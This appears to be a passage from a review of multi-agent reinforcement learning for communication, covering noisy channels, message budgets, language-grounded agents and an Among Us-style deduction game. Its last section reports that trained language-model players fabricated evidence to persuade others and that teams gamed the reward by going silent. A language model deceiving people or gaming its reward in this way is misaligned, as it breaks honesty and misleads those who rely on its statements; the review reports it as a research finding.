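The ablations are more informative about the second stage. Without DIAL, the agents learned to reach the booths but again did no better than guessing. Once they had found the channel, they still faced a version of the one-bit game, which they could not solve from reward alone. DIAL also failed without the mutual-information terms, presumably because too few hints got through to train the speaker. The researchers removed these terms together, so the case for needing both the bonus and the loss rests on the argument above and the speaker's behaviour in the booths.

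Replacing off-belief learning with ordinary Q-learning in the first stage also lowered performance significantly. This is a little surprising, because off-belief learning trains the listener to treat hints as noise, and a DIAL speaker gets no gradient from a listener whose value estimates don't depend on its messages. The listener must still have responded to messages enough for a code to form, either because some response survived the first stage or because it returned during the second.

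### Choosing between booths

A second maze tested whether agents would pick the best of several channels. It had a perfect booth, a booth with a 0.4 penalty for use, and a noisy booth that dropped some of the hints. The noisy booth was closest to the speaker.

Every method learned to avoid the booth with a penalty, because the penalty was subtracted directly from the reward. Agents with the flat bonus then went to the noisy booth, which was closer than the perfect booth and earned the same bonus. Agents with the mutual-information bonus usually continued to the perfect booth.

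If the speaker gives both hints equally often and does nothing else, a booth that drops a fraction $d$ of them carries $1-d$ bits per hint. A booth that drops half the hints therefore carries half as much information as a perfect one. At a drop rate of 10%, the perfect booth carries only 0.1 bits more per hint, and the speaker visited it less often, probably because the small gain no longer justified the longer walk. This experiment covered only the first stage, so it shows which booth the agents chose but not how well they would have communicated there.

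### When every action is a message

The method depends on strong assumptions. It needs a simulator to calculate the effect of actions the speaker didn't take, and off-belief learning needs a model of what each agent should believe. The researchers used exact beliefs so that errors in learned ones wouldn't affect the results. They chose by experiment when to switch from the first stage to the second, and suggest that future work could make the switch automatic once the agents reach a channel consistently. The speaker has only one bit to convey, using two hints that are already available as actions.

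The bonus rewards any action that changes what another agent observes, which in most environments includes ordinary movement. The agents in this maze are in separate rooms, but if they shared one, the speaker could collect the bonus by walking back and forth in front of the listener. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that visually rich settings would contain many such confounding changes, and that transmission delays would make a message's effect harder to identify.

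Physical contact has the same effect. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and each could feel where the other was going. They succeeded almost every time without messages, so a message channel had little room to improve their results. If the robots had been offered a bonus for affecting each other's observations, they could easily have earned it by pushing and pulling.

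### Links that fail

Later work has mostly studied channels that the agents already know about but can't always rely on. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) lists limited range as one of the main practical constraints and finds few methods that can handle noisy messages.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trains agents for links whose failures come in bursts or depend on distance. It also uses mutual information, but between messages and the listener's actions. The reward rises when those actions depend on messages that arrived intact and falls when they depend on lost messages. The table gives average rewards in a 25-step game of tag.

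| Training | Tested with perfect links | Tested with most messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| One message in five dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| The same, with the mutual-information reward | 134.7 | 138.0 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 |

The drop from 75.9 to 1.5 shows that agents trained with perfect links relied on them, but it overstates the value of the messages. Agents trained without messages scored 71.2 when few arrived, almost as much as the communicating team scored with perfect links. They scored only 5.2 with perfect links, but suddenly receiving messages may have confused them. The best method did as well when most messages were lost as when all arrived, so much of its advantage probably comes from better movement. The scores also vary widely, with standard deviations of up to 90.

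Training on the same pattern of failures as in the test helped further. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, it improved the reward from −127.6 to −98.0 at a medium level of loss. But this requires knowing in advance how the channel behaves, which agents in the phone booth maze have to find out.

### A few messages per episode

A channel can also be limited in time. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) gave two agents at most one, three or five messages each while they followed written directions through photographed buildings. One agent walked the whole route, and the other started halfway along it.

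To avoid learning from a reward that arrives 15 to 20 steps after a message, the researchers first ran the agents without messages. They then marked the steps at which one agent chose wrongly while its partner chose correctly, and trained a gate to recognise those steps. With a budget of three messages, the gate sent messages on 83% of the first three steps and 1% of the next four.

Gupta and colleagues argue that early messages align the agents' internal states, and the states did become more similar. But navigation hardly changed. In unfamiliar buildings, the first agent succeeded 8.9% of the time with messages and 8.7% without. In familiar ones, it succeeded 20.1% of the time with messages and 20.9% without. The gate, as the paper describes it, makes the agent that is about to go wrong send a message, even though its partner has the useful information. This may be part of the problem,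 along with the agents' poor navigation.

Agents in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also communicated most in the first few steps, but with a clearer purpose. They were searching for prey on a 10-by-10 grid while communicating over a simulated wireless link, and early messages helped them test the link and work out where the others had started. With less bandwidth, they sent fewer messages and maintained their performance, while TarMAC's performance got worse.

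### Meeting in order to talk

Robots that explore caves or large buildings face a problem closer to the phone booth maze, because they have to decide whether communicating is worth the trip. *IR2* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to decide when robots should separate to explore and when to reconnect to share maps. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), each robot uses the places where communication has worked before to estimate how much effort reconnecting would take. This avoids fixed meeting points, which can force long detours once the robots have moved on.

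These robots exchange maps in a format that their designers chose, so they have to learn when to meet but not what the messages mean. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025) fixed the meaning of even one-bit messages. Their five robots patrol six areas and use links that appear and disappear at random to pass on which areas are occupied. Because the robots know what each bit stands for, the researchers could prove that the team gives every area its required share of attention, up to a small error, even if the robots are never all connected at once.

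## Starting from human language in gridworlds and a social deduction game

The patrolling robots of Agorio and colleagues didn't have to agree on a code, because their designers had fixed what each bit meant. Designers can also fix the meanings of words. If the speaker already uses "north" to mean north and the listener already understands it, both $x$ and $y$ in the one-bit game start well away from zero. Agents with a shared code still have to learn what is worth saying and how to act on what they hear.

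Agents can learn a small vocabulary while they learn to act, or they can start as language models that already know English.

### Learning to describe the view

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route. In their main task, four predators search a grid for two wandering prey, and each predator sees only the 5-by-5 block around it. During training, a hand-written program called the oracle turns each view into a short description, such as "Prey North East". Each agent then learns four things at once:

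1. A decoder learns to produce the oracle's description from the agent's own view. These words are the agent's message to the others.
2. A language encoder learns, by contrastive training, to turn incoming words into a vector that matches the situation described.
3. A value network learns to predict the team's reward from all the agents' observations and messages.
4. A policy learns to choose moves from the agent's own view and the messages, using a multi-agent version of PPO.

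The decoder's loss for a description with words $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and a view $o$ is

$$L_{\text{caption}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p(w_k\mid o,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the right description is "Prey North", and the decoder gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and "North" a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.80. If the second probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. As with autoencoded messages, the speaker can improve even if no other agent listens. However, the oracle's descriptions include only what its author considered relevant.

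The researchers wrote a separate vocabulary for each kind of task:

| Task | Agents | What the words describe | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey on a grid | 4 | Where the prey are | 6 |
| Foraging on a grid | 4 | Where resources are, and their colour, which shows how many agents must collect them | 9 |
| Coordinated placement on a grid | 2 | Where coloured landmarks are; both agents must stand on the same colour | 11 |
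| Predator-prey in continuous space | 2 | Where the prey is | 6 |
| Colour reference in continuous space | 2 | The colour and position of the partner's target | 8 |

Toquebiau and colleagues compared these agents with silent ones and with three kinds that sent vectors of real numbers. The first kind learned its messages from the task alone, and the second also used an autoencoding loss. The third had access to the oracle's descriptions during training and learned to send vectors close to a pretrained encoding of them.

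Over seven runs per method, the agents that used words finished ahead in all five tasks and learned faster in three. They struggled most with coordinated placement, especially early on. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the agents that sent vectors used two or four real numbers. The third comparison is the fairest because its agents learned from the same descriptions as the agents that used words. Its agents usually did better than the others that sent vectors, but in coordinated placement they did no better than silent agents.

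Part of the lead came from learning language, even without communication. In pursuit games on an 18-by-18 grid, agents that learned to describe what they saw but sent no messages outperformed silent agents that had learned no language. Learning to name the prey's position apparently helped them represent it, which is useful for catching prey with or without a partner.

Two other variants changed what the agents sent. Agents that sent their own descriptions did about as well as agents that sent the oracle's, so they had learned the language well enough for this task. Agents that broadcast their raw observations did worse than those that used words, although raw observations contain at least as much information. Their listeners had to learn from reward which parts of the observations mattered.

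### Partners from other teams

A shared vocabulary should help agents work with partners they have not trained with. To test this, the researchers formed teams of four predators from different training runs. The teams ranged from those with one newcomer to those in which every agent came from a different run. Each kind of team played 25,000 episodes.

Agents that used words had the highest success rate in every kind of team, and their success rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. It fell more for agents that sent vectors, including those trained to match the encoded descriptions, so learning from the same descriptions was not enough to make their messages compatible.

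Silent agents performed almost as well when teams were mixed, so different habits of movement alone seem to do little harm. Silent agents may also coordinate less, however, in which case mixing would hurt them less. The moderate loss among agents that used words may mean that each team had learned its own way of responding to the same words. All the partners came from the same algorithm and oracle, so this is an easier test than working with a person or a differently designed agent.

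In a further test, the researchers placed trained agents in an empty grid and sent them messages by hand. They measured how much each message changed the probability of an action $a$:

$$c(a)=\frac{p(a\mid\text{message})}{p(a\mid\text{no message})}-1.$$

If an agent moves up 20% of the time without a message and 30% of the time after "Prey North", then $c$ is 0.5. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect of "Prey West" was less clear because they already tended to move left. Different words shifted the agents' moves in different directions, which is good evidence that they responded to the content of messages and not just to their arrival, but this evidence covers only the next move.

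### Finding the imposter

Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started with language models. Their game is based on Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while a fifth player, the imposter, tries to kill them. Players see only their own room, and a crewmate working on a task sees nothing. When someone reports a body, the living players each speak twice, using up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter, and lose when only one of them is left.

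One player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Crewmates earn some reward for completing tasks, but the reward for winning or losing, +1 or −1, arrives only at the end. That reward doesn't reliably show whether a vote was right, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote for an innocent player and win because the others chose better. When the researchers applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a model that could already identify imposters, it soon lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

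Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals that arrive during the discussion. Before the first message and after each one, the game polls the living crewmates. It records the probability that each model would vote for each player, without affecting play. If $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, the listening loss is

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\ln \pi(q\mid\tau).$$

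A crewmate that assigns a probability of 0.25 to the actual imposter has a loss of 1.39, which falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training on this loss teaches the model which observations and remarks point to the imposter, whatever the result of the game.

The speaking reward uses the same polls. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter after a message, and $B_{t'}$ the sum at the previous poll. The speaker earns

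$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'}.$$

Suppose three crewmates are alive and assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to the true imposter. After one of them speaks, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The sum has risen from 0.9 to 1.3, so the speaker gets a reward of 0.4. If the message had lowered the sum to 0.6, the reward would have been −0.3. Like its forerunner, the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, this reward arrives soon after the message, but the speaker earns it only by moving the others towards the right answer. The listening and speaking signals both depend on knowing the imposter's identity during training.

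Untrained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters won fewer than 20% of games. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the smaller model considerably, and adding the listening loss produced another large gain. With both the listening loss and the speaking reward, crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, though the speaking reward contributed only a small part of the improvement.

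In Treasure Hunt, by contrast, the speaker's loss helped more than the listener's. The difference makes sense because the finder had to invent a code, while a language model can say from the start whom it suspects. The models lacked the ability to draw the right conclusion.

The doubled win rate overstates the effect of communication, because the listening loss also teaches crewmates to reason from their own observations. For instance, a crewmate that witnesses a murder learns to be almost certain who the imposter is. A comparison with scrambled discussions would separate the two effects.

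The first results also came from games against an imposter that did not learn. The researchers then trained imposters to win and to lower the probability that crewmates assigned to the true culprit, and trained new crewmates against them. After a few rounds of this training, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run.

### Removing one message

The speaking reward compares polls taken before and after a message. Another way to value a message is to remove it and measure how much worse the listener does. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) uses this approach with two to six speakers, each of which sees one picture of a scene. All the speakers see the question, and each writes one message of at most about 60 words. A listener that sees no pictures reads the messages and picks one of several answers.

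Training changes only the speakers. Since the listener stays fixed and already understands English, the speakers don't have to wait for it to learn a code. The algorithm samples four sets of messages for each question. The reward $R_k$ for set $k$ is the probability that the listener gives to the correct answer. Under joint credit, every speaker receives the same score,

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

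where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the four sets. Removal credit adds a term for each speaker $i$:

$$A_{i,k}=A_k+\lambda\,\frac{R_k-R_k^{-i}}{\sigma_c}.$$

Here $R_k^{-i}$ is the reward when the listener reads every message except speaker $i$'s, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term.

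Suppose the four sets earn 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the first set has a joint score of 1.6. With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma_c=0.25$, its three speakers might receive the following credit:

| Speaker | Listener's probability without this message | Difference | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.2 |

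Speaker 1's message receives most of the credit, as it should. Speaker 3's message misled the listener slightly, but training still reinforces it because the messages as a group did well. Scoring a message by removing it also undervalues repeated information. If two speakers report the decisive fact, removing either message changes nothing, so neither speaker gets extra credit.

Chaudhuri and Ghosh also tried substitution credit, which replaces a speaker's message with the messages it wrote in the other sampled sets. The table shows one model's accuracy on 677 test questions that a screening model classified as requiring at least one picture.

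| Training of the speakers | Correct answers | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Joint credit | 34.7% | 48.6 |
| Removal credit | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| Removal credit, with a different update rule | 34.0% | 52.4 |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% | 131.7 |
| No speakers: one model sees every picture | 38.7% | – |

Training closed up to 65% of the gap between the untrained speakers and the model that saw everything. Removal credit's lead of 0.5 points over joint credit is little reason to prefer it, because a score near 35% on 677 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The speakers with removal credit also went far over the 60-word limit, and nothing in their training penalised this. Joint credit did best among the methods that kept to the limit.

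Substitution did worse than no training, which is surprising because comparing a message with the speaker's other attempts seems a sensible way to improve it. This may be because a message gets almost no credit for a useful fact that all the other attempts also contain.

The ranking did not hold for a second model. With that model, changing the training questions shifted accuracy under joint credit by 6.1 points, more than the differences between credit methods. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve messages written in English, but it only weakly supports the claim that the improvement comes from scoring messages one at a time.

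### How rare is credit for messages?

Few methods for training teams of language models give credit to individual messages. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) classified 84 works available by early May 2026, including some benchmarks and older methods. Twenty-three attach reward or credit to whole agents, ten to roles and two to messages. One of the two bases a message's reward on the outcome of a debate. The other, C3, is the only one that estimates what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. Zhang selected the works by hand and warns that the counts don't show how common each approach is in the field.

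The same author's later survey, Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers 69 papers up to the end of July. It includes four core methods for multi-agent credit assignment and concludes that current methods reward only task actions, not the value of messages between agents. Both surveys appeared before Chaudhuri and Ghosh's paper.

The surveys agree that credit for messages is rare but describe C3 differently. According to the first, C3 values individual messages by sampling substitutes. According to the second, it removes a whole turn or agent and uses a language model to estimate how the rest of the run would have gone. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which presents C3, supports the first description, because C3 assigns a value to each message and reruns the conversation from there instead of predicting the result. The second survey also spells out the abbreviation differently,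 so it may describe an earlier version.

Rerunning is practical for language models because the text so far may be all that the next model needs. *The Trace Is the State* points out that going back to an earlier decision in a physical task means resetting the world, which is difficult or impossible. A gridworld simulator can be reset, but testing each message requires another replay.

Without such replays, the records of past episodes may not show whether a message helped. Suppose an agent always sends A when a hidden door is open and B when it is closed, and the team always succeeds. A is the worse message on average if it would have failed with the door closed, but the better one if B would have failed with the door open. The records are identical in both cases. Zhang proves in the second survey that in such cases one cannot tell from the text alone even whether a message's effect is positive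 or negative.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser form of credit. It credits a whole agent by comparing the team's result with what the team would have achieved without that agent. This often helped pairs of language models solve mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets. In Chaudhuri and Ghosh's task, each speaker sends only one message, so removing the message also removes everything the speaker contributes. Their results therefore don't show how well removal credit would work for an agent that sends hundreds of messages, a few of them important.

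### Silence, relevance and trust

Language models can still learn to stay silent. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, some teams learned to send blank lines during the discussion and vote out the imposter, the only player who spoke. This worked almost perfectly against an imposter that had not adapted, but it would fail once the imposter learned to keep quiet too. The researchers prevented this strategy by leaving one crewmate untrained in each game, so the others could not rely on every crewmate staying silent.

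The speakers in Chaudhuri and Ghosh's task also had less reason to send useful messages when they could earn reward without communicating, as a silent collector can in Treasure Hunt by finding treasure. Adding questions that the listener could answer without a picture cut the speakers' messages from 108 words to 29. Accuracy on the questions that required pictures fell from 35.2% to 27.2%, slightly below that of untrained speakers.

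Knowing what words mean also doesn't tell an agent which facts to mention. In the gridworlds of Toquebiau and colleagues, the oracle's designer made that choice. The predators can report where a prey is, but they have no words to say which one they intend to chase. Agents that invent their own code could in principle signal such a plan. A fixed vocabulary is easier to learn and to read, but agents can only use it to say what its designer foresaw.

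More discussion did not help untrained language models much, even though they could say anything. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh had speakers exchange descriptions for four rounds before the listener answered, accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 29.1% for a single round. Having each speaker ask another speaker one question raised accuracy to 31.2%.

Accurate messages can mislead if the listener can't tell what they refer to. In one test, five speakers looked at aerial pictures of the same area, which contained two tennis courts. One speaker reported a blue court, another a red court and a third two green ones. The listener added them up and answered four with complete confidence. The speakers had described their pictures correctly and stayed within the word limit, but they had no shared way to show they were describing the same courts.

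In the imposter game, listeners also have to decide whom to believe. The trained imposters copied the way crewmates talked and accused innocent players. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support others' accusations, so they sometimes helped the imposter.

The crewmates lied too, often making up evidence to persuade the others to eject the right player. The speaking reward encourages this because a false story that leads the others to the imposter earns as much as an accurate one. Sarkar and colleagues think this could be dangerous outside the game and call training for truthfulness an important next step.
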